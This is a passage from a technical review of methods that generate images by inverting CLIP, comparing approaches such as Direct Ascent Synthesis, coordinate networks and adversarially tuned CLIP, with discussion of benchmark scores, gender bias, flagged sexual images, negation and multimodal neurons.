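The pictures are usually recognisable. For "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals", Kazemi and colleagues obtained a picture that combines all these elements. But they report no measure of image quality, so the only scores for their method come from a later paper by a rival group.

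### Many resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker also work at several sizes, but they optimise all of them together. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, builds the picture from a stack of images $P_r$, each $r$ pixels wide and high, with sizes from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224. It enlarges them all to full size and adds them up:

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

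The function tanh keeps every brightness value between 0 and 1. Whitaker had tried a similar stack in an open-source project in 2022.

The stack makes broad patterns grow faster than fine ones, although it can still produce any picture, including static, because its largest image could do so by itself. Suppose a picture is a row of four pixels, built by summing images of one, two and four pixels, and ignore the tanh. If the gradient is +1 at every pixel, the one-pixel image receives a gradient of 4, each pixel of the two-pixel image receives 2, and each pixel of the four-pixel image receives 1. With a step size of 0.1, every pixel in the sum brightens by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the gradient is instead +1, −1, +1, −1, it cancels out in the two smaller images, and each pixel changes by only 0.1, a seventh as much. In a real picture the difference is far greater, since the 1 × 1 image receives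 the summed gradient from all 50,176 pixels.

The stack is therefore a preconditioner, like the scaled Fourier search in *Feature Visualization*, so using few steps may help to keep static out. Fort and Whitaker use 100 steps of stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2.

Each step takes a lot of computation, though. The method makes 32 copies of the picture, adds noise to each and shifts it by up to 56 pixels in each direction. To leave room for the shifts, it optimises a picture 336 pixels wide and crops it to 224 at the end. All the copies go through three versions of CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on different data, and the method averages the gradients. The whole run requires 9,600 image evaluations. Fort and Whitaker say that one model is enough and that using three improves the pictures only marginally. They also found that some CLIP models worked especially badly, for no obvious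 reason.

The target can combine several prompts, with a weight $w_i$ for each:

$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(V(x),\, T(p_i)\big).$$

CLIP recognises written words, so the search can raise the similarity by writing the prompt into the picture. To discourage this, Fort and Whitaker add the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" with a weight of −0.3, or −0.6 for some pictures. Many of their pictures also use a positive weight for words that describe polished computer graphics. Some of the visual quality therefore comes from prompts they chose by hand.

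The paper's evidence that the stack matters is a set of three pictures. Searching over pixels directly gives an adversarial pattern. Adding the random changes and the extra models gives some structure, and adding the stack as well gives a natural-looking picture. The paper reports no scores, so readers have to judge this by eye. It also shows that the power spectrum of a generated picture falls off roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency, as in photographs. But the stack makes broad patterns form faster whatever the target is, so the spectrum may be due more to the stack than to CLIP.

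### A picture stored as a small network

D'Orazio and colleagues don't store the picture as pixels at all. They use a coordinate network, which takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour:

$$f_\theta(i,j) = (r, g, b).$$

Running the network once for each position produces the picture. The gradient from CLIP goes back through the pixels to the weights $\theta$, and only these weights change.

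The network has five hidden layers of 256 units, which makes about 265,000 weights and biases. That is more than the 150,528 colour values in the picture, so the network isn't too small to represent static. The restraint comes from its activation function and from the order in which the layers learn. If $u$ is a unit's weighted input, its output is

$$z = \sin\big(\omega\,(|u| + 1)\,u\big),$$

with $\omega = 25$. The sine wave gets faster as $u$ moves away from zero. At $|u| = 1$ it oscillates three times as fast as at $u = 0$. By choosing the initial biases suitably, one can make the early layers handle coarse structure and the deeper ones fine detail.

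The search then tunes the layers in that order. One layer at a time gets the highest learning rate, and the rates of its neighbours fall off along a bell curve. The peak moves from the coarse layers to the fine ones over 400 steps. In D'Orazio and colleagues' example, a desert at sunset, colour appears first, then shapes, then texture. Without the schedule, stripes appear almost immediately and stay.

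At each step, the method draws the picture, makes 32 altered copies and averages their embeddings before comparing them with the target. This can give a higher similarity than averaging the copies' separate similarities. If the embeddings of two copies lie 30 degrees to either side of the target, each has a similarity of 0.87, so the average similarity is also 0.87. But the average embedding points exactly at the target and has a similarity of 1, because the two errors cancel. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, make the related point that an average over several copies isn't the embedding the encoder would give to the picture itself. They were discussing CLIPAG, which processes a batch of altered copies in a similar way.

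### Help from retrieved photographs

The search starts from a blurred photograph rather than from noise. D'Orazio and colleagues use an index of captioned photographs from LAION-Aesthetics, a large collection from the web. They find the caption closest to the prompt, take its photograph and blur it with a Gaussian of between 10 and 20 pixels. At 10 pixels, the blur leaves less than 1% of a wave that repeats every 20 pixels and 45% of one that repeats every 50, so only soft blobs of colour remain. They then train the coordinate network to draw the blurred photograph.

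Small changes to the weights can alter such a picture a great deal. The training therefore applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights of the coordinate network:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\Delta\| \le 0.01\|\theta\|}\; L\big(f_{\theta+\Delta},\, \text{blur}(x)\big).$$

The network thus learns to draw the picture well even when its weights are changed by up to 1% in the most damaging way, so the first steps of the inversion are less likely to ruin the starting picture.

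The method also uses photographs to guide the search. It retrieves the eight whose embeddings are closest to the prompt's and averages those embeddings, giving more weight to closer matches. An extra loss term, with a weight of 0.5, pulls the picture's embedding towards this average.

D'Orazio and colleagues tested how much the starting photograph matters by running the search from unsuitable ones, such as a blurred lake for a prompt about oranges in a bowl. The pictures still showed the subject of the prompt, but the starting photograph influenced the layout and, even more strongly, the colours. Some of the layout and colour in a finished picture may therefore come from the retrieved photograph rather than from CLIP.

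### The modality gap

CLIP embeds images and text in slightly different regions, and the offset between them is called the modality gap. The training loss does little to remove this gap because softmax depends only on the differences between similarities. If every similarity in a batch fell by 0.5, the loss would stay the same.

For inversion, the gap means that the prompt's embedding is a place where photographs don't normally end up. D'Orazio and colleagues report that optimising a picture to match it directly often produces artefacts or written words. They therefore move the target into the image region first. They take the 256 captions closest to the prompt and put their embeddings into the columns of a matrix $E_T$, with the embeddings of the matching images in $E_I$. Then they look for the rotation $R$ that best carries one set onto the other:

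$$\min_R\; \|R E_T - E_I\|_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R = I.$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. If the singular value decomposition of $E_I E_T^\top$ is $U\Sigma W^\top$, where $U$ and $W$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal, the best rotation is $R = UW^\top$. Strictly, the condition also allows reflections. The new target is $R\,T(p)$.

In two dimensions, suppose two captions lie at 10° and 20° and their photographs at 50° and 60°. The best rotation is 40°, which maps each caption exactly onto its photograph, so a prompt at 16° gets a target at 56°, between the two photographs. A picture that reaches this target has a similarity of only $\cos 40° \approx 0.77$ to the original prompt. Maximising similarity to the prompt would instead produce a picture at 16°, 34° from the nearest photograph.

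CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so 256 pairs can't determine a rotation of the whole space. The method has to assume that the prompt's embedding lies mostly in the subspace its neighbours span, which is more likely for an ordinary caption than for an unusual one.

DALL-E 2 uses a trained diffusion model to convert CLIP text embeddings into image embeddings. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (2025) proposes replacing a trained model like this with optimisation against CLIP. Inversion is then one stage of a system that generates images.

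### Tuning CLIP before inverting it

Adversarial training improves the pictures from CLIP, as it did those from ordinary classifiers. Ganz and Elad fine-tuned the image encoder on photographs altered to match their captions less well, and kept the text encoder frozen. They changed colour values by only about one brightness level, less than is usual in robustness research, because they wanted clearer gradients more than security and worried that the encoder would lose what it had learned.

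Their model, CLIPAG, then makes pictures by optimising pixels for 1,000 steps, with random changes but no penalty. The optimisation starts from blobs of colour. To make these, Ganz and Elad fit a simple statistical model to 16 × 16-pixel photographs of 200 classes, draw random samples from it, and use CLIP to choose the one that best matches the prompt. The method also worked when it started from random noise. The pictures are often colourful and cartoon-like, and some contain words, such as an attempt to spell "fiesta" in the picture for a prompt about a "vibrant fiesta".

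CLIPAG still needs the random changes. Energy-based CLIP (Ganz and Elad, 2024) removes the need for them by adding a second training objective. This objective treats the negative of the cosine similarity as an energy, which should be low for real pairs of images and captions and high for everything else. During training, the current model generates pictures for the captions in the batch, from noise in 50 steps. Training then lowers the similarity of these pictures to the captions and raises that of the real photographs.

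Adversarial training prevents a tiny change from giving a good photograph a low score, and the energy objective prevents a bad picture from getting a high score. In a short trial, the energy objective alone produced meaningless output, while adversarial training alone produced meaningful but unrealistic pictures.

To measure the difference, Ganz and Elad trained the same large convolutional encoder with and without the energy objective and made 30,000 pictures with each. The objective lowered the FID from 82.0 to 26.7. Random changes during the search lowered it to 47.6 without the objective, but weren't needed with it. The type of encoder also made a large difference. A small convolutional encoder scored 34.8, while a vision transformer with a similar number of weights did worse, at 68.3, and left a visible grid from its patches.

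The energy objective makes this model less useful as evidence about ordinary CLIP. Ganz and Elad trained it to distinguish photographs from pictures it had generated, so its training was partly generative. The pictures it generates for the same prompt also look rather alike.

Croce and colleagues change CLIP's embeddings as little as possible. Their training keeps a copy of the original encoder, $V_0$, and minimises

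$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \big\|V_0(x) - V(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2,$$

with $\varepsilon$ at four brightness levels. The new encoder learns to give an altered photograph the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. This takes no captions, and the original text encoder still fits.

Croce and colleagues then inverted prompts in the simplest way, starting from a noisy grey image and using no random changes. The original CLIP produced mostly noise, while the robust versions produced clearly recognisable subjects, including famous people and paintings. Kazemi and colleagues obtained recognisable pictures from ordinary CLIP, but their search used random changes. When Croce and colleagues optimised several altered copies together, the original CLIP could also produce meaningful pictures, though the robust versions still did clearly better.

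### Scores on MS-COCO captions

D'Orazio and colleagues compare most of these methods on captions from MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs with descriptions. The table gives their results, where CLIPSIM is the cosine similarity times 100.

| Method | CLIP tuned | FID | CLIPSIM | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | No | 140.1 | 61.4 | 4.8 |
| Fort and Whitaker, one CLIP model | No | 161.8 | 22.7 | 5.7 |
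| Fort and Whitaker, three CLIP models | No | 121.6 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, without aids | No | 92.7 | 46.9 | 9.5 |
| D'Orazio and colleagues, full method | No | 72.5 | 38.6 | 9.5 |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 42.3 | 34.7 | 18.7 |
| Energy-based CLIP, vision transformer | Yes | 68.3 | 34.5 | – |
| Energy-based CLIP, largest model | Yes | 23.4 | 33.5 | – |

The results for ordinary CLIP come from 10,000 captions, while those for the tuned models come from their own papers, which used 30,000 images. FID tends to be higher for smaller sets, so the comparison slightly favours the tuned models, but this probably doesn't explain the 30-point difference between CLIPAG and the coordinate network. CLIPAG also beats the energy-based transformer, although it lacks the energy objective. CLIPAG's search takes 1,000 steps instead of 50 and uses random changes.

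By comparison, GLIDE, a diffusion model trained to generate images, has an FID of 12.2. Even the best result from an untuned CLIP is much worse, but D'Orazio and colleagues say they weren't trying to match such models.

The row "without aids" is the fairest test of what CLIP can do by itself, because it starts from random weights and leaves out the starting photograph, the pull towards similar photographs and the rotation. The FID worsens from 72.5 to 92.7 but is still better than that of either version of Direct Ascent Synthesis. Much of the improvement over earlier methods therefore doesn't depend on retrieved photographs, but the full method does use them, so the claim that it uses "CLIP alone" is too strong. D'Orazio and colleagues point out that these photographs come from a different collection, whose embeddings are far from those of MS-COCO. The method is therefore unlikely to be simply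 retrieving the test images, though a photograph of another kitchen can still provide the layout and colours of a kitchen.

These figures also don't support Fort and Whitaker's view that using three models makes only a marginal difference, since it lowers their method's FID by 40 points. Neither they nor Kazemi and colleagues reported such scores, so the comparison depends on how well D'Orazio and colleagues ran their competitors' methods. Something may have gone wrong in the MS-COCO run of Direct Ascent Synthesis with one model. Its CLIPSIM there is 22.7, not far above the score for plain noise, although the method maximises the similarity that CLIPSIM measures. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, it scores 38.1.

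In a separate test on only 1,000 captions, D'Orazio and colleagues removed parts of their method. Removing the schedule that tunes coarse layers before fine ones gave the worst FID, 185.1. The effect of the rotation is unclear, because they describe the version with an FID of 111.3 as lacking only the rotation in their text, but as lacking the schedule too in their table. If the table is right, also removing the rotation improved the FID from 185.1 to 111.3, when one would expect it to get worse.

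### Why the highest CLIPSIM is a bad sign

Kazemi and colleagues' method produces pictures with by far the highest CLIPSIM, 61.4, but also the lowest Inception Score and one of the worst FIDs. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which is very plausible. CLIPSIM is nearly the quantity that the search maximises, so a high value mainly shows that the search succeeded.

Good pictures score far below 61. The image generators CogView and NÜWA score 33.2 and 34.3 in Ganz and Elad's comparison, and Imagic's edited pictures score about 30. A score of 30 corresponds to an angle of about 72° between the picture and text embeddings, while 61.4 corresponds to 52°. The search has evidently moved the picture's embedding across part of the modality gap, to a region that photographs don't normally reach. It can do this by adding patterns that people can't interpret.

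The test on 1,000 captions fits this explanation. Removing the protection against changes in the weights, the rotation or the pull towards photographs raised CLIPSIM from 38.8 to between 43.0 and 49.5, and worsened the FID each time. In the main table, the version without aids also has a higher CLIPSIM than the full method. Ganz and Elad saw the same pattern with a tuned encoder. CLIPAG with random changes had a higher CLIPSIM than energy-based CLIP (33.4 against 31.7) but a much worse FID. They also found that mixing some noise into good pictures raised the pictures' CLIP score.

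A higher CLIPSIM is a good sign up to roughly the level of a good picture, but suspicious above that. Scoring with a different CLIP model helps, as Ganz and Elad did for some of their tests, although adversarial patterns can carry over from one model to another. Recognisable pictures with strange colours can have a poor FID, so an FID of 140 doesn't mean that Kazemi and colleagues' pictures fail to show what the prompt describes.

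### Rebuilding a photograph from its CLIP embedding

The same methods can target the embedding of a photograph instead of a sentence, which is a form of representation inversion. Fort and Whitaker use embeddings of 512 numbers, nearly 300 times fewer than the photograph's colour values. In their examples, the resulting images kept the main elements of the scene, the overall layout and the style, but details varied from one run to the next.

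Croce and colleagues, again without random changes, got only noise from ordinary CLIP. From a robust version with a 640-number embedding, they recovered subjects, colours, structure and even small details such as writing. Reconstructions from different starting points differed mainly by small shifts, and some were mirror images. The robust encoder apparently gives a scene and its mirror image almost the same embedding.

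D'Orazio and colleagues also reconstruct photographs, but their search starts from a blurred copy of the original, which already contains the colours and rough layout. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the embedding contains them too. Fine details of faces and buildings still come out distorted or displaced.

Croce and colleagues noticed that inverting an image embedding gives more realistic pictures than inverting a sentence, and suggest that the modality gap is the cause. Another possible reason is that a photograph's embedding is more specific. It can indicate the colour of a wall or the position of a chair, while a sentence such as "a kitchen" leaves these details to be determined by other parts of the search. One could separate the two explanations by inverting the same sentences with and without the rotation, using a robust encoder and no retrieved photographs. If the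 gap is the main problem, the rotation should remove most of the difference in realism.

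## How inverting CLIP compares with inverting a classifier

Inverting CLIP and inverting a classifier are nearly the same calculation, with a sentence's embedding taking the place of a class's weights. A classifier learns one set of weights per class from labelled photographs, while CLIP's text encoder computes a new set for any sentence. Researchers can therefore study questions that a list of 1,000 classes doesn't cover, such as whether CLIP associates a job with men or women.

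### Labels, scores and training data

| | Classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | The classes on a fixed list | Any sentence |
| Score | A logit with no upper limit | A cosine similarity of at most 1 |
| Rivals during training | All the other classes | The other captions in the batch |
| Training data | Photographs with curated labels | Web images with the text found alongside them |
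| Result of a plain search over pixels | Mostly static | Mostly static |
| Usual remedies | Random changes, smoothness penalties, several image sizes, adversarial training | The same |

The main practical advantage of using sentences instead of class labels is being able to change a single word and compare the pictures. When Google visualised a classifier's "dumbbell" class, the dumbbells had arms attached, and there was no way to vary the request using the class list. With CLIP, one could invert "a dumbbell on an empty floor" and see whether the arms disappear. Sentences can also combine things that rarely occur together. Kazemi and colleagues inverted a prompt for a floating castle held up by balloons, and they compare this blending of concepts to that of text-to-image generators.

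Cosine similarity has an upper limit of 1, but good pictures score around 0.3 with CLIP, so the limit doesn't make the scores much easier to interpret. To interpret either a logit or a cosine similarity, one needs to know what real photographs score.

CLIP also has no fixed list of rivals. With a classifier, one can maximise a class's probability to find out what separates it from the other classes. With CLIP, the researcher has to choose the rival sentence. If the picture's embedding $v$ and the two sentences' embeddings $t_1$ and $t_2$ all have length 1, then

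$$\cos(v, t_1) - \cos(v, t_2) = v \cdot (t_1 - t_2).$$

Subtracting one embedding from another cancels whatever they have in common. Subtracting "a doctor in a hospital" from "a nurse in a hospital" should remove most of the hospital from the target, leaving mainly the difference between nurses and doctors. The negative weights in Direct Ascent Synthesis already allow such targets, but Fort and Whitaker used them mainly to prevent faults. They used them to discourage writing in the images, and gave the phrase "multiple exposure" a weight of −0.3 to prevent several images from overlapping.

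An ImageNet label names an object, while a caption from the web may give a person's name, a mood or a camera angle. CLIP can therefore learn associations that a classifier has no labels for. Captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture, so CLIP has few examples from which to learn what "no" means.

### Image sizes in turn or together

The remedies for static carried over from classifiers to CLIP with few changes. Kazemi had helped to develop Plug-In Inversion, and Kazemi and colleagues kept its practice of optimising many altered copies of the image at once. They replaced ColorShift with milder colour changes and added rotation and rescaling.

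Working at several image sizes also carried over from classifiers to CLIP, though the methods do this differently. DeepDream works through its octaves one after another, as Kazemi and colleagues do with their three sizes. At the largest size, DeepDream takes only ten steps, each of which changes the colour values by 1.5 levels on average. The total change therefore averages at most 15 levels out of 255, which is enough to add eyes and fur but not to rearrange the scene.

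Fort and Whitaker optimise images of all their sizes together. Their 1 × 1 image, which sets the overall colour, still receives a gradient at the last of the 100 steps, so broad structure can still change after details have formed. D'Orazio and colleagues describe this method as coarse-to-fine, which is true only in the sense that broad patterns grow faster than fine ones.

DeepDream and Direct Ascent Synthesis also use small images for different purposes. DeepDream runs the network on a shrunken photograph, so each unit responds to a larger part of the scene. Direct Ascent Synthesis always gives CLIP a full-size picture, and the smaller images only affect how that picture changes.

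### Gender in the pictures

Kazemi and colleagues inverted ten prompts about people 100 times each, starting from different noise each time. They used OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 for the inversions and a second OpenAI model, ViT-B/32, to classify each resulting image as showing a man or a woman.

| Person in the prompt | Pictures classed as women, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nurse, kindergarten teacher, midwife | 100 each |
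| Firefighter, construction worker | 1 each |
| Mechanic | 3 |
| Successful student in university | 2 |
| Person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| Person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| Thief or criminal | 4 |

When a prompt included "male" or "female", at least 98 of the 100 pictures matched that word. (One figure caption gives 100 men for the student, but the text and the table both give 98.)

The student result is weak evidence that CLIP associates success with men, because the prompts about low-paid people and criminals gave almost the same result. The search seems to produce a man whenever nothing in the prompt suggests a woman. The pictures of nurses and mechanics are better evidence of a stereotype, because they differ from each other.

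The counts also don't measure how strong the association is. Suppose making the person look male raises the picture's similarity to a neutral prompt by just 0.001. A search for the highest similarity would then tend to produce men nearly every time, which could give a count of 98 out of 100. But if CLIP were used to choose between a male and a female version of the picture for that prompt, softmax at the sharpest temperature in Radford and colleagues' paper would give the male version a probability of only 52.5%.

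The judge is another weakness, because it was probably trained on the same image–text pairs as the inverted model and had to choose "man" or "woman" even if the figure was unclear. If it associates overalls with men, it may class a vague figure in overalls as a man. It classed all 100 pictures of a "female" mechanic as women, so it does not go by clothes alone. But those pictures presumably contained strong cues, so we can't infer from them how it handles unclear ones. Human judges who could answer "unclear" would be a better check.

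Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge a broader limitation in that they used CLIP to generate pictures, which people don't normally do. The same behaviour may not appear when CLIP classifies or searches photographs.

### Pictures flagged as sexual

Some harmless prompts led to sexual images. Kazemi and colleagues inverted the names of nine celebrities 100 times each and checked the results with the Stable Diffusion safety checker, which flags unsuitable pictures. It flagged between 7 and 94 of the 100 pictures per name, mostly far more for women than for men. It also flagged pictures for "A beautiful landscape" in three runs that started from different noise.

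The checker isn't independent of the model under study. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 as the checker's parent model. Adversarial patterns made for one CLIP model can also affect others, so some of the flags may be false alarms. They can't all be false, because Kazemi and colleagues describe nudity in the pictures they published, but the exact counts are uncertain without human checks.

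This also complicates comparisons between models. The counts ranged from 1 to 43 for a version of CLIP from the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion web images, and from 3 to 53 for one trained on the smaller LAION-400M. Kazemi and colleagues take the differences as a sign that the training data needs better curation. However, the checker may respond less to patterns made for these models because it is more closely related to OpenAI's model.

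The comparison between the two OpenCLIP models is fairer. The checker flagged more pictures from the model trained on LAION-400M for eight of the nine names, and other researchers had already documented explicit material in that dataset. This is reasonable evidence that the training data matters.

To find out where the sexual content came from, Kazemi and colleagues looked for the words whose embeddings were closest to each prompt. Some of the names were close to sexual words, so CLIP's text encoder had apparently learned the association. The 20 words closest to "A beautiful landscape" were all harmless, but sexual and insulting words were close to the finished picture. About a sixth of the word list consisted of offensive words and body parts, so 20 random words would include about three of them. Even so, the contrast suggests that the landscape's problem arose in the image encoder or the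 search.

The distinction matters for Stable Diffusion, which uses a CLIP text encoder but generates images with a diffusion model. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion's problems with sexual content may come from the text encoder. This is plausible for people's names, but the landscape result doesn't support it.

D'Orazio and colleagues report that Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP tuned to remove harmful content, blocked harmful pictures in preliminary experiments. They give no figures, but this also suggests that such pictures come mainly from CLIP rather than from the search.

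### Sentences with swapped roles

When Kazemi and colleagues inverted CLIP with the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten", they got an image of a big kitten chasing a small dog. A prompt about a mannequin in a black leather jacket and a gold skirt also went wrong. They conclude that CLIP treats a prompt more like a set of words than a sentence.

Two pictures are weak evidence for this. If CLIP ignored which animal was big, about half of the pictures should still come out right by chance, and Kazemi and colleagues don't report how many did. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this properly in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They paired each image of two objects with a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". On three datasets, CLIP gave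 the correct caption the higher similarity in 50% to 56% of cases, hardly better than guessing.

Koishigarina and colleagues then studied each encoder separately, training a linear classifier for each object to predict its attribute from an embedding. On combinations absent from the training data, these classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time for images and at least 99% of the time for text. As a control, they trained new encoders to recognise only which attributes were present, not which objects they belonged to. Accuracy with these encoders fell to 66% for images and 85% for text.

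Each of CLIP's encoders therefore does record which attribute belongs to which object, but the two encoders represent this information differently. As a toy example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, and the image encoder uses the first to record which object is orange, while the text encoder uses the second. An image of an orange square has the embedding (1, 0), the correct caption (0, 1) and the swapped caption (0, −1). Both captions have a dot product of 0 with the image, so CLIP scores them equally. If we move the text encoder's second number into first place, the dot products become 1 and −1. Koishigarina and colleagues made a similar change by training a linear transformation of the text embeddings on captions with swapped attributes, which made CLIP clearly better at picking the correct caption.

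Inverting a sentence means searching for an image whose embedding matches the sentence's text embedding, so this misalignment affects the result. The big kitten therefore isn't evidence that the text encoder mixed up the animals. One could test whether the misalignment is responsible by applying the linear transformation to the prompt's embedding before the search and counting how often the dog comes out bigger.

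### Negated and abstract prompts

D'Orazio and colleagues inverted five negated prompts, such as "This is not a photo of a dog", and five abstract ones, such as "An object without any definable attributes". They wanted to see how CLIP handles text unlike its training captions. They published the pictures but didn't measure how often the negated object appeared in them.

The full method isn't well suited to this test because it starts from a blurred photograph whose caption is close to the prompt. For "This is not a photo of a dog", that could easily be a photograph of a dog, so a dog in the result might come from the starting point rather than from CLIP. The paper's pictures from the plain version, which starts from random weights, are better evidence. Still, it's hard to say what a correct picture would look like, since almost any picture without a dog satisfies the prompt.

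Retrieval and multiple-choice tests have clearer answers. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 79,000 examples covering 18 variations of such tasks. One kind requires the model to find images that contain one thing but not another. The models often did no better than chance.

The training captions are a likely cause. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of them contain negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that captions with a negation often don't match their images.

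### Units inside CLIP

Units inside CLIP can also serve as targets, as they can in a classifier. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied a convolutional version of CLIP and found units that respond to one idea in several forms. The best-known example responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic character Spider-Man. OpenAI's summary of this research, *Multimodal neurons*, compares this unit to a human neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

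A single optimised image can't easily show so many forms. Goh therefore developed faceted feature visualisation, which makes separate images of what activates a unit among faces, written text, logos, buildings and other kinds of picture. Goh and Michael Petrov first discovered the Spider-Man unit from the dataset images that activated each unit most, rather than from an optimised image.

The researchers also tested whether such units affect how CLIP classifies images. One unit responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". They could make CLIP classify a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to it.

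Some units also showed harmful associations, such as one for the Middle East that was linked to terrorism. Looking at units provides evidence of bias that doesn't depend on inverting a sentence.

Not every concept has its own unit. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no unit for the city and suspect that CLIP stores this information as a direction or in some more complex form. A sentence is a useful target in such cases because its embedding specifies a direction, so there is no need to find a unit first.

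Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared CLIP's vision transformers with ones trained only as classifiers. They maximised one coordinate at a time, summed over all the image patches, much as Zhu and Cangelosi later did. This gave mostly static for the 768-number vectors used in attention. It worked much better for the feed-forward layers, which have 3,072 numbers per patch, perhaps because the larger space mixes fewer features in each coordinate.

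The image generated for one CLIP unit showed what looked like skulls and tombstones. The ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most also included zombies and bloody weapons, so it seems to respond to death in general. The image for another unit showed a disco ball, and its top photographs showed boomboxes, speakers and a record player. Ghiasi and colleagues found no such units in the transformers trained as classifiers. They suggest that CLIP needs broader categories because captions vary much more than ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

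For a third unit, the optimised image showed a crowd of people, but the photographs showed many copies of all sorts of objects. The unit apparently responds to repetition, so the optimised image alone would have been misleading. Other interpretations are less convincing. The image and photographs for one unit in the fifth layer had sharp internal borders. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that this unit detects captions such as "before and after", but it could just as well detect the borders themselves.

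They identified these units by eye and don't report how common they are. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers newer support from features learned by sparse autoencoders. One CLIP feature responds to car accidents in both news photographs and stylised drawings, while DINOv2, which learned from images without text, has no single feature for both. The two models also learned from different images, so the captions may not be the only reason for the difference.

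The older results concern single neurons, which may not be the best targets. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that learned features were easier to interpret than neurons in a human study of CLIP, DINOv2 and an ordinary vision transformer. Repeating Ghiasi and colleagues' comparison using learned features, and counting the abstract ones in each model, would be more informative than examining a few selected neurons.

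### Whether more training data gives better pictures

Kazemi and colleagues consider inversions of CLIP much better than those of classifiers, and speculate that this is because CLIP learned from more images. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, while ImageNet has about one million images in its usual version and 14 million in its largest. To support this, they inverted three CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 architecture, trained on 400 million, 15 million and 12 million pairs. The models trained on the two smaller datasets produced visibly worse pictures.

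This is suggestive, but they judged the pictures by eye, and the smaller datasets also came from other sources, with different kinds of images and captions. The comparison with classifiers is weaker still, because a classifier also has a different training objective. The same difficulty applies to Zhang and colleagues' finding that photographs were easier to reconstruct from CLIP than from a classifier.

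Other results suggest that the amount of training data isn't the whole explanation. Croce and colleagues greatly improved the pictures through adversarial tuning, without using any captions. Fort and Whitaker had difficulty explaining why some CLIP models worked so badly, which should have been easier if the amount of data were decisive.

The OpenCLIP models would allow a better test of how more training data affects inversion. The LAION-2B model learned from about five times as many images as the LAION-400M model, and both datasets come from the web. Kazemi and colleagues inverted both models but compared only how often the checker flagged the results. Measuring the FID for a shared set of prompts would be more informative. To separate the effect of the data from that of the training objective, one could compare a classifier trained on the 14 million ImageNet images with a CLIP model trained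 on the same images and generated captions.

### Whether classifiers are hidden generators

Fort and Whitaker conclude that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models". D'Orazio and colleagues say more cautiously that such models may have untapped generative potential. Neither group trained a generator, so much of what appears in the pictures must come from CLIP.

The best argument for their view is that the constraints stay the same for every prompt. A stack of image sizes contains no information about volcanoes or castles, and neither does a random shift. If changing the prompt turns a volcano into a castle, CLIP must have supplied the difference. The exception is the retrieved photographs in D'Orazio and colleagues' full method, which change with the prompt. But the plain version, which doesn't use them, still had a better FID than the other groups' methods for untuned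 CLIP.

CLIP can't reliably distinguish a picture from static. Ganz and Elad showed, by altering noise, that static can score as high as a good picture, so a search that relies on this score alone doesn't favour the picture. CLIP provides something like $p(y \mid x)$, how well the sentence $y$ fits the picture $x$, while the constraints provide a crude version of $p(x)$. Trained generators learn both from data, but here researchers write much of $p(x)$ by hand.

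A generator should also produce varied pictures for the same prompt. D'Orazio and colleagues ran one prompt several times and measured how much the pixel values varied between runs. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the variance was 0.0447 for their method and 0.0060 for Direct Ascent Synthesis, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.21 and 0.08. The researchers regard the higher variance as a sign of realistic diversity because it is close to that of natural images. But pure noise, with every brightness equally likely, has a variance of 0.083, so a high value doesn't show that the scenes differ meaningfully. The low value for Direct Ascent Synthesis does suggest that its pictures are rather alike.

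The claim about "all" discriminative models goes beyond the evidence, because Fort and Whitaker used only CLIP models to generate pictures from text, not all of which worked well. Plug-In Inversion gives the broader claim some support, since it produced class images from dozens of classifiers, and other networks could often recognise the class. But those images had unnatural colours, and an image can have recognisable content without looking realistic.

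Two controls would show more clearly what the trained network contributes. Running Direct Ascent Synthesis on a CLIP model with random weights would show what the constraints produce by themselves. Running it on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with a class logit as the target, would test whether the method works beyond CLIP.

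## Checking whether a visualisation can be believed

It is easy to check how strongly a finished image excites the chosen unit by running the image through the network. People usually want to conclude more, such as what the unit detects in ordinary photographs. Researchers have tested such conclusions by measuring whether the images help people predict the network's responses, and whether the network processes the images as it does photographs. They have also worked out how much an image that maximises a response could reveal even if the search were perfect.

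### Choosing which of two photographs excites a unit

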